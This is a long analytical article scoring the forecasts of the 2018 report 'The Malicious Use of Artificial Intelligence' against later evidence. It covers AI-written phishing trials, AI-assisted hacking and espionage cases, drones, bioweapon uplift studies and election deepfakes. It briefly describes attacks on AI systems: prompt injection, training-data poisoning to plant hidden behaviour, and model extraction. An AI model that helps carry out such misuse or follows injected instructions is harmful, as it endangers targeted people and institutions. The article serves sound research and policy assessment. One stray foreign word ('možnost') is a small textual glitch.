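# The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" and how its forecasts held up

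## What the report said and how its forecasts can be checked

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and 23 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 100-page study of how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm others, and of what researchers and policymakers could do about it. They worked at 14 institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the US think tank Center for a New American Security, and OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. The subtitle begins with "Forecasting", and OpenAI also presented the paper as a forecast of misuse in its 20 February announcement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). Enough time has passed to check the forecast, but doing so takes some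 preparation because few sentences in the report are predictions that a reader could simply mark right or wrong.

The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics before the participants split into groups to think up attacks and then defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and some outside experts. The workshop ran under Chatham House rules, which forbid attributing remarks to speakers, and the authors admit that they still disagreed on many points. The report is therefore a compromise, and any given claim in it may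 be stronger or weaker than what a particular author believed.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" defines malicious use as use intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society. It excludes accidents, indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and races between developers who skimp on safety to get ahead of one another. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice by mistake is therefore not evidence for or against the forecasts. The report considers only AI that existed in February 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within the next five years, a period that ended in about February 2023.

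"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" divides its subject into three domains. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to hold free and truthful public discussion and to make legitimate policy based on it. The domains overlap. For example, hacking a robot to injure its owner is an attack on both digital and physical security.

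### From six properties of AI to three claims

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" starts from six properties of AI systems and examines how each could help an attacker. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Software that finds flaws in a program can help its owner or an attacker, and a drone that can deliver a parcel on its own needs little change to deliver a bomb. AI systems are often efficient, meaning that once trained they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, though the report acknowledges that people still learn most tasks from far less data. They are also often scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies let them do the task many more times. New methods also spread quickly, since other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks and many papers come with the code.

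The report's first general claim, derived from these properties, is that AI will expand existing threats. If an attack takes fewer resources, more groups can carry it out. If it can be scaled up, groups already able to carry it out will do so more often, and against people who previously weren't worth the effort. The report's running example is spear phishing, a fraudulent message tailored to one target using information about that person. To do this well by hand, an attacker has to choose a target, study the target's friends and colleagues, and write something those people might plausibly have sent. An attacker who automates part of this work no longer even needs to share a language with the target.

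AI also lets attackers stay anonymous and at a psychological distance from their victims, which supports the same claim because people may become more willing to attack. This looks like the weakest step in the argument. The supporting evidence is that military drone operators, who still watch their targets and pull the trigger, often develop post-traumatic stress. That shows physical distance does not remove distress, but it does not show how many more people would kill if a machine watched the targets for them.

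The claim that AI will introduce new threats rests on the two remaining properties. The first is that AI can exceed human ability. An attacker might use it to imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, or to steer every drone in a swarm at once, which no team of people could do. The second is that AI systems fail in ways of their own. An attacker can add bad examples to the data a system learns from (data poisoning), or alter a stop sign so slightly that a driver still reads it correctly but a self-driving car does not (an adversarial example). If many machines share one model, one such attack may make them all fail together. This second source of new threats depends on ordinary users adopting AI, because the attacks target systems already in use.

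Last, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" forecasts a change in the typical character of attacks. Attackers have long had to choose between quantity and quality. Generic phishing very rarely succeeds but is profitable because it reaches so many people, while tailored phishing works better but costs too much to send to everyone. Cheap automation weakens this trade-off, so attacks should become more effective and more finely targeted. Anonymity should make them harder to attribute, and attacks on AI systems should become more common as AI spreads.

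This explanation of how AI would change threats is persuasive, and most of it follows from ordinary economics. But the six properties imply only the direction of each change, not its size or date. A reader couldn't use them to predict whether spear phishing would double or grow a hundredfold, or in which year.

### Which sentences are forecasts

The 2018 report contains several kinds of statement that look like predictions, and the authors commit to some much more firmly than others. The general claims above are the firmest. The authors write that progress in AI "will" have these effects, subject to a condition about defences. The scenarios are short illustrations of possible attacks, some of them written as fiction. The authors say that these are not definitive forecasts, that some may prove technically impossible within five years, and that others may be possible but never happen. It would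 therefore be unfair to count each scenario that didn't occur as a false prediction. The scenarios can still be judged as a set, because if hardly any had happened, the authors' sense of what was plausible would look poor.

Near the end, the report also gives hypotheses about the contest between attack and defence in the "medium term". This period begins five or more years after publication and lasts until AI no longer needs human input for either. It starts roughly where the five-year window ends, so the years since 2023 are the right test for these hypotheses. One is that the largest harms, such as an attack on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, are also the least likely, because the organisations with the most to lose will protect themselves first.

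Turning any of this into something checkable means naming a quantity and a direction, as in these examples.

| Statement in the 2018 report | Kind | Checkable form |
|---|---|---|
| More actors will carry out familiar attacks, more often and on more targets | General claim | The number of groups using AI for a given attack, the attacks per group and the range of victims all rise after February 2018 |
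| Attacks will become more finely targeted | General claim | Tailored messages make up a growing share of all phishing |
| Attacks will become harder to attribute | General claim | Investigators identify the culprit less often in AI-assisted attacks than in similar attacks without AI |
| Attackers use AI to speed up the discovery of software flaws | Scenario | A real attacker, as opposed to a researcher, finds a new flaw with AI and exploits it by February 2023 |
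| People will be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking | Hypothesis | After 2023, defences reduce losses from hacking more than losses from deception |

The phishing row comes almost directly from the report, which gives a rise in the relative prevalence of spear phishing as an example of the trend it forecasts. The attribution row is much harder to use, because when nobody traces an attack, its use of AI may also go unnoticed.

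### Obstacles to a score

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses phrases such as "we expect" and attaches no probabilities to its forecasts, which rules out the standard scoring methods. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, could calculate a Brier score for AI researchers because the survey had asked them for probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

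Forecasts without probabilities can still be graded if they are written for that purpose. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten falsifiable predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. For looser text, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* is a closer model. It grades a scenario of AI progress written in 2021, giving each statement up to two points for correctness and multiplying the result by a difficulty rating from one to five, so that obvious predictions earn less. But someone has to rate the difficulty afterwards, when whatever happened tends to look easy to foresee.

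A second obstacle is that the forecasts are conditional. The general claims hold "absent the development of adequate defenses", and similar conditions recur in the chapters on each domain. If a predicted attack never became common, the authors may have been wrong, or defenders may have done what they urged. The condition makes sense in a document meant to change behaviour, but it also means that any failed forecast could be excused. Each check should therefore include whether anyone built a relevant defence. If nobody did and the attack still did not become common, the forecast was wrong. If somebody did, the case stays open unless there is evidence that the defence was the reason.

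Some scenarios were also already happening in a limited form in 2018, as the authors acknowledge. Gizmodo's reviewer complained in *New report on AI risks paints a grim future*, a news article from the time of the launch, that parts of the study told readers what they already knew. Forecasts about these scenarios should count as correct only if the practice grew or became more harmful after 2018, not if it merely continued.

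Sources also differ on the deadline for the forecasts. The University of Cambridge's press release for the launch, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, is about misuse "in the coming decade", and in it Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's director and a co-author, speaks of the next five to ten years. An AFP story, published by SecurityWeek as *Top Experts Warn Against 'Malicious Use' of AI*, repeated the five-to-ten-year range. The report itself uses five years, as does CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019). An attack that first appeared in 2025 would therefore miss the report's deadline but fall within the press release's. The report's five years should take precedence, although strictly they limit which technologies it covers, and only some sentences use them as a date by which things will happen. One such forecast is that, if open access to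 cutting-edge research continued for five years, attackers' ability to do harm with digital and robotic systems would increase significantly.

Nobody appears to have published an item-by-item scoring of the 2018 report. The nearest substitute is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that sets out the evidence for each type of misuse. It finds, for instance, that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain limited. Because it describes the situation in early 2026, scoring the forecasts also requires other sources that show what had already happened by February 2023.

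### Four questions and three kinds of evidence

That finding on scams shows why each forecast needs more than one verdict. Whether a misuse happened, when it happened, at what scale and with how much harm are separate questions, and a forecast can be right on some and wrong on others. A forecaster may correctly predict an attack but get the date wrong by five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, reports that Jack Clark drew a similar lesson from his own warnings about an early OpenAI language model. An attack may also happen when predicted but do very little damage.

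The answers also depend on what counts as evidence. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes three stages in judging whether people will misuse an AI system.

A harm is plausible if the system can cause it even once. Testers usually check this by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker. One success proves that the harm is plausible, but testers who fail may have missed an ability that a better prompt or an added tool would bring out.

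Performance means how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and whether it beats the tools that attackers already have. In a field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators, who answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often. This is good evidence that a campaign of fake constituents' letters could work, but not that anyone has run one. Comparison with existing tools matters just as much. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result caught policymakers' attention, although the exercise had not tested whether a search engine would have done as well.

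Observed use concerns whether real actors carry out the misuse in practice. Goldstein and Sastry look for the exact application, the actor and the frequency, since forecasters often identify the general threat but get the details wrong. In the 1980s, US analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the people who caused trouble with it were criminals hiding from the police. Observed use is the only direct evidence that a misuse happened, but it is badly incomplete because attackers hide, and the known cases may differ systematically from the unknown ones.

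A laboratory demonstration can show that a forecast in the 2018 report was reasonable, but only observed use can show that it came true. Severity has to be judged separately, because the framework mainly addresses how likely a misuse is, and a frequent misuse may still do little harm.

### A worked example: the Black Hat survey

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" includes a forecast about hacking with a number and a deadline, taken from a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed that AI would be used for attacks within 12 months. The report cites this after saying that experts seem to expect AI-enabled attacks soon, if they have not already begun. It adds that its authors knew of no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks.

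The survey was more limited than this suggests. The security company Cylance asked 100 attendees in late July 2017, according to its post *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017). In the body of the post, 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers "could" use AI offensively, but the subheading says they believed AI "will" be used this way in the coming year. The 2018 report follows the subheading. The trade press made the same change, as in SC Media's *Hackers will weaponize AI, survey says*. Cylance also had a commercial interest, since its product was AI-based protection, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* pointed out.

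The 62% figure is the share of respondents who said "high possibility", not the probability of the event. Suppose respondents gave that answer whenever they put the probability at 50% or more. The 62 who said so could all have put it at 50% and the other 38 at zero, for an average of 31%. Or the 62 could have been certain and the others just short of 50%, for an average of about 81%. The survey result fits both, and nobody knows what probability the respondents actually counted as high. If the 100 had been a random sample of experts, sampling error would add about nine or ten percentage points either way, but there is no sign that they were.

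The 2018 report's statement that no attack had been documented does not refute the survey either, because the report came out less than seven months into the 12-month period, which ended about the end of July 2018. Settling the question would require a malicious program or attack records from that period, and an independent analysis showing that a real attacker had used a trained model, not a fixed set of rules, to choose what to do. "AI" would also need to be defined beforehand, since a loose enough definition would include ordinary automation and make the forecast true from the start.

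The best-known candidate comes from Darktrace, another security vendor. In July 2017, Business Standard's *Hackers find ideal testing ground for attacks* reported the company's account of malware at a firm in India that learned as it spread and mimicked the behaviour of the system's users. Darktrace called this "early indicators" of AI. That November its chief executive, Nicole Eagan, told Norton (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Set to Compound Cyber Challenges*, about an attack using "rudimentary machine learning", which seems to be the same case. Both accounts depend on Darktrace's own claims, so they cast doubt on a flat denial that any such attack had occurred but do not disprove the authors' narrower statement about public documentation.

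On the first of the four questions, whether it happened, the Indian case was reported but is unconfirmed. It predates the survey, so it cannot count as evidence that a forecast about the following 12 months was correct. It is known to have occurred at only one company, and Darktrace said it had found the program before it could do any damage.

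## Forecasts of hacking, phishing and physical attacks

The central prediction behind the digital scenarios is that AI would weaken the trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring an attack to each of them. Tailoring a message is profitable when the added chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success to the attacker, exceeds the cost of tailoring. If software cuts that cost from several dollars of skilled labour to a few cents, people with very little to steal become worth targeting. Phishing is the best test of this prediction because researchers have measured both how often people click and what each message costs.

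### Phishing

In one of the 2018 report's fictional scenarios, an AI system works out from a woman's online profile that she likes model trains, and criminals use this to send her a brochure infected with malware. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had little evidence for this. It cites a system from the security company ZeroFox that wrote tweets tailored to each user's interests. Its makers, Seymour and Tully, reported in 2016 that between 30% and 66% of 90 Twitter users clicked the link in the tweet. This was a small demonstration by researchers, and Twitter made it easier because people don't expect tweets to be long or carefully written.

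Three later trials used email. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared ordinary phishing emails with emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and emails that people designed using a set of rules for making phishing credible. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested software that searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and wrote the email without human help. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on a far larger scale, as part of security training for staff at a German university. The table gives the share of people who clicked.

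| Trial | People | Ordinary phishing | AI-written | Carefully written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44%, not personalised | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54%, personalised | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | about 4% | 10%, personalised | 24% |

The trials used different people and different emails, so their rates can't be compared with each other, but the ranking within each trial is informative. In 2023, shortly after the five-year window closed, AI emails were more effective than ordinary phishing emails but much less effective than those written by experts. A year later, they were apparently as effective as the experts' emails.

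That second result is weaker than it looks. With about 25 people per group, the 54% for AI emails has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The participants had also given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find online. Everyone in the expert group received the same email, an invitation to join a research project, so the AI matched a good template rather than a message written for one person.

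Czybik and colleagues compared phishing emails written by a person with ones written by AI. A senior researcher spent five minutes researching each of 100 staff members and two minutes writing to them, and 24% of them clicked. The click rate for the AI emails was less than half that, but each email cost about three cents.

Czybik and colleagues say that people clicked on AI-personalised phishing emails almost three times as often as on generic ones. This probably overstates the benefit of personalisation, because everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, while most of the staff who got a generic one had none. Among the 600 or so people with public information who got a generic email, click rates averaged just under 6%. People who got personalised emails clicked about 1.7 times as often as this group.

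Even so, AI changes the economics a great deal. If skilled labour costs $30 an hour, seven minutes of tailoring an email by hand costs $3.50. This raises the chance of a click by about 18 percentage points, so it pays only if a click is worth more than about $19. The AI version raises the chance by only about four points, but it pays once a click is worth more than about 70 cents. The hand-written email remains the better investment for valuable targets, so the trade-off has not disappeared, but it has become much weaker, as "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted.

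Attackers can probably do better now than this trial did. It used small open-weight models on a single graphics processor, and the staff had received a warning about phishing a week before the emails began. The university did let the emails past its spam filter, but the filter caught only one of 3,949 when the researchers tried it. Unexpectedly, the staff with the most information online clicked on AI emails about half as often as the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles until few personal details remained in the email, so having more data on a victim did not make the attack more effective.

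None of these trials measured what criminals do. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge it very likely that AI contributed to the recent rise in phishing, since several organisations have caught attackers using it. But the forecast was that tailored messages would make up a growing share of all phishing, and nobody seems to have published figures over time that would settle whether they have. Czybik and colleagues quote an estimate from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. If that is roughly right, nearly all phishing emails were still generic when Barracuda did its count.

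Complaint totals are no better a guide to the scale of AI-assisted phishing. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. The FBI's annual figures show that all of that rise came before 2022, when few criminals had access to a capable language model. AI-assisted phishing did happen, but the AI became good enough only around or after the forecast's deadline, and its scale and harm remain unmeasured.

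### Hacking and the search for software flaws

The 2018 report also forecast that attackers would use AI to find flaws in software and to automate more of each attack. The leading example at the time, the program that won a 2016 contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, did poorly against human experts. Bengio and colleagues report that in the final of a later DARPA contest, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model from their employer Anthropic, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

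The forecast was right about what AI would be able to do, but it looks wrong about attacks within five years, because there is no well-documented case from before February 2023 of a real attacker using AI to find a new flaw and then exploiting it. Even in Bengio and colleagues' review, three years later, the examples of new discoveries come from companies and competitions, while the state-linked attackers used AI to analyse flaws that others had already disclosed. No attack in those five years resembled "WannaLaugh", the report's imaginary ransomware, which uses AI-discovered flaws to infect hundreds of millions of devices.

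Most evidence of attackers using AI comes from the AI companies. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Anthropic's Claude models to prepare attacks by developing tools, mostly malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines after breaching a network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

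The rating reflects how worrying an account looks to Anthropic, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching risky accounts relative to the others, which seems a lot for six months but is not impossible. The sample also includes only the 832 accounts with enough detail to classify, and an account that leaves more detail may also look more dangerous. Account holders' requests changed much less than the ratings did. For example, searches for user accounts inside a network became about 9% more common, and phishing became about 9% less common.

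Individual cases are better evidence of what attackers can now do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Bengio and colleagues, the attackers automated 80–90% of the work and stepped in only for critical decisions. Guru and colleagues write that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations and to work out how much to demand from them. This resembles a scenario in the 2018 report in which criminals use AI to estimate what victims would pay. Both cases came more than two years after the deadline for the report's forecasts.

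OpenAI's reports give a less dramatic impression. In October 2025 the company wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, but were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a short summary of OpenAI's February threat report, adds that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. Each provider therefore sees only part of an operation, and none can see what attackers do with open-weight models on their own machines.

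It is also hard to tell how much difference AI made to an attack. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, which supports the 2018 claim about expanding threats more than the one about new threats. But they do not attribute the overall growth in attacks to AI. They cite a source that found an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in one year, yet judge AI's contribution to data theft limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection could also explain some of the growth in recorded attacks.

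The espionage campaign counts against the forecast that AI would make attacks harder to attribute. The attackers worked through Anthropic's service, so the company could study what they did. An attacker using an open-weight model would leave no such record, so the forecast may hold up better for such attacks.

### Attacks on AI systems

The forecast that attackers would increasingly exploit weaknesses in AI itself has held up less well so far. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to do this, including corrupting the information a system relies on and prompt injection, which means putting malicious instructions in a system's input. A more ambitious kind of data poisoning would interfere with a model's training to plant hidden behaviour, but they write that nobody has established whether this is feasible in practice.

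Model extraction, or working out a remote system's parameters from its answers, has succeeded only in part. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. Companies worry more about rivals who train their own models on another model's answers, which copies its behaviour without revealing its parameters. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. There is no well-documented case from the five-year window of "human-like denial of service", in which AI agents overwhelm a website by behaving like ordinary visitors. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because attackers were already disguising floods of automated traffic as human visitors before 2018.

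### Drones, vehicles and robots

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" notes that Islamic State and Hamas had already used human-piloted drones in attacks, so some of its physical threats were not really predictions. The forecast left to assess is that AI would let small groups do much more damage by making such weapons autonomous. The scenarios include one person launching many armed drones, swarms that coordinate at machine speed, and self-aiming rifles for unskilled shooters. In the most elaborate, a cleaning robot sweeps the corridors of a German ministry until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes.

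Armed drones spread enormously, but mainly through states at war. Russia and Ukraine have used small, cheap drones in vast numbers since 2022. People fly most of them, although some can follow a target on their own for the last stretch if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. New Scientist reported that Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, which would put swarms on the battlefield within the five-year window. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* stresses small groups and individuals rather than states, suggesting that some of the most worrying attacks might come from them, and compares such attacks to mass shootings.

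Such attackers have kept using drones, but there is little sign that they have used AI. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. In November 2021, drones struck the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Both men survived. In October 2023, a drone attack on a military graduation in Homs, Syria, killed at least 80 people, and no group claimed it. Autonomy would have added little to these attacks, because the attackers knew where their targets would be and needed only a pilot or a set of coordinates. The report was right that drones would remain a threat, but it seems to have overestimated how much small groups needed AI to use them.

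By February 2023, the end of the forecast period, no terrorist was publicly known to have used a self-driving car as a weapon or a commercial robot to carry out an assassination. One reason may be that few such machines were in use. The closest incident to the robot scenario came in 2024, when hackers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities and shouted abuse at the owners through the speakers, as Australia's ABC reported. Nobody was hurt, and the hackers did not need AI.

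"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also forecast a growing gap between attack and defence, because defences against drones are expensive and have to cover many places, while attackers can buy cheap hardware anywhere. The war in Ukraine mostly supports this forecast. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy or damage bombers worth far more than the drones. The targets were air bases, which the report had predicted would be among the better-protected places. But defence has also become cheaper. The report raised the možnost that drones that catch other drones would cost too much, but by 2025 Ukraine was using inexpensive interceptor drones against Russian ones. Outside war zones the forecast remains largely untested, since so few terrorists have tried to exploit the gap.

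### Biological weapons

None of the 2018 scenarios involves biological weapons, which have since become one of the main worries about AI misuse. The main text and Appendix B, which lists research questions, discuss biology only as another dual-use field from which AI researchers could learn, for instance about when to withhold dangerous results. One workshop participant, however, came from the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction.

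The omission is hard to excuse on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen the problem within five years. In 2022, inside that window, researchers took an AI tool meant to make drug candidates less toxic and made it design more toxic ones, using modifications that Bengio and colleagues call trivial. That experiment concerned chemicals, but it suggests that the whole subject met the report's own test of plausibility. By 2025 an OpenAI model could outperform 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

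Whether AI would help a novice is less clear. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Very few people in either group completed the set, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and its result applies only to models from mid-2025. The 2018 report missed this threat, which has changed how companies release their models, although there is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to carry out a biological attack.

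## Forecasts of deepfakes, disinformation and surveillance

In 2018 a clear recording was usually enough to settle an argument about what a politician had said. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* said that authentication still had an edge over forgery, but that AI might erode that edge, so that people could no longer trust what they saw in a recording and anyone caught on camera could more easily claim the footage was fake.

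People have lost most of their ability to tell fakes from real recordings by eye or ear. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and in others people often did no better than chance at spotting deepfakes. Detection software does about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the standard test sets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, in which most chatbots failed to recognise AI-made images, audio and video, including ones they had made themselves. Cameras that digitally sign their recordings can still help to prove where footage came from, but most footage is unsigned.

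### Leaders saying things they never said

One scenario in the 2018 report involves highly realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory comments they never made. The best-known case from the five-year window came in March 2022, when hackers posted on a Ukrainian news channel's website a video of President Volodymyr Zelensky appearing to tell his troops to surrender. The video was a poor fake, Zelensky denied it the same day, and there is no sign that any soldiers obeyed.

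More convincing fakes came after the deadline, and they used only audio. Shortly before Slovakia's September 2023 election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss. In January 2024 a political consultant used a copy of Joe Biden's voice in automated calls discouraging New Hampshire Democrats from voting in a primary, which Biden won.

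By the 2026 US midterms, campaigns were openly publishing deepfakes of their opponents, which the scenario did not anticipate. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, describes an ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, that shows his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. Talarico had made the remarks in the ad, but not in that setting, and a notice discloses the use of AI after 20 seconds. PolitiFact reports that an earlier ad from the Republicans' national Senate committee showed a fake Talarico reading out real posts. The committee's spokeswoman, quoted in The Express Tribune (2026), said that Democrats were panicking after hearing Talarico's "own words". That defence has some merit, but Talarico's opponents chose the tone and expression, which affect how his words come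 across. Other ads invented more. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* describes one that portrayed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic colleagues.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That ratio implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, which is the main reason it sounds dramatic. Dale Leal cites an estimate of over $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so AI ads made up less than 2%. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university lab that tracks political advertising, counts an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if the press or an ad-tracking firm has reported it, or if the lab's own staff spot it and confirm it. This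 method misses AI use that nobody noticed and includes ads that AI merely enhanced, so the total does not measure spending on deepfakes alone. In one of the lab's counts, 69% of the ads did not disclose their use of AI.

The most thorough count of AI-generated images shared by ordinary users comes from Canada. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the April 2025 vote and ran them through a detector trained on more than five million images. It flagged 5.9% as AI-generated. On 1,220 images that the researchers had checked by hand, the detector caught 78% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. If those rates held for the whole sample, the true share was about 6.6%, and about one in eight flagged images was real.

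Livernoche and colleagues use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, and just under half of those they found were harmless political content or not political. Harmful political deepfakes drew 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic images that imitated news were rare but drew more views than most other political deepfakes. Right-leaning accounts shared AI images more often than left-leaning ones (9.2% against 3.9%), but many of the left-leaning accounts were on Bluesky, where such images were scarce. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%. The study did not cover video or audio, the subject of the 2018 scenario.

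Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's 2024 database of AI use in elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) similarly describes deceptive deepfakes in the 2024 elections as more limited than researchers had expected, with some important exceptions. The cases that make the news may also be unrepresentative, since scholars cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) think that coverage concentrates on deepfakes and extreme cases and neglects routine uses of AI.

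The forecast was right that such fakes would appear. One did within five years, though it wasn't realistic, and their numbers grew quickly only later. No election result is known to have depended on a deepfake. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won in Texas despite being among the most deepfaked candidates. The ads may still have had an effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them.

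### Real recordings dismissed as fake

The forecast that people would dismiss real evidence as fake came true sooner. At the end of 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had been ill and out of sight for months, appeared in a New Year's video. Opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup. Later tests found no sign of manipulation. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of a rally.

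It is less clear whether such denials work. In experiments between 2020 and 2022, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) told more than 15,000 American adults about a real political scandal, then showed some of them the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched it on video. This suggests that people still largely trusted video at the time. Convincing AI video has become much more common since then, so the result may no longer hold.

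### Mass-produced and personalised propaganda

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also forecast that AI would write propaganda in bulk and tailor it to individual voters, for example in swing districts. The easiest part of this forecast to test is whether AI-written text persuades people. Bengio and colleagues collect experiments that measured how many percentage points people's stated agreement moved.

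| Experiment | People | Effect of AI | Effect of human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda articles | 8,221 | 21 | 23 (real covert propaganda) |
| Policy issues, written messages | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Policy issues, mostly conversations | 76,977 | 12 | not tested |
| Conversations against conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 16.5 | not tested |

The propaganda experiment used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so this ability arrived well within the five-year window. The effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted at least two months. But personalisation, which the forecast stressed, has mattered less than expected. Some studies find that it adds about three points, while others find little or no effect.

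Persuasion also depends heavily on the setting. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models shifted opinions by 3.5 points on average. The effect was large when researchers told the models to argue for a side, but models that only discussed the topic had no measurable effect. The paper compares the average with campaign ads, which moved vote choice by 0.7 points in another study, and concludes that the models are at least as persuasive. That comparison favors the models, because telling a researcher your opinion right after a chat is much easier than changing your vote. Distrust weakens persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a strong warning that the model was biased against people's own party cut its effect by 28%, but a covert campaign would be unlikely to include such a warning.

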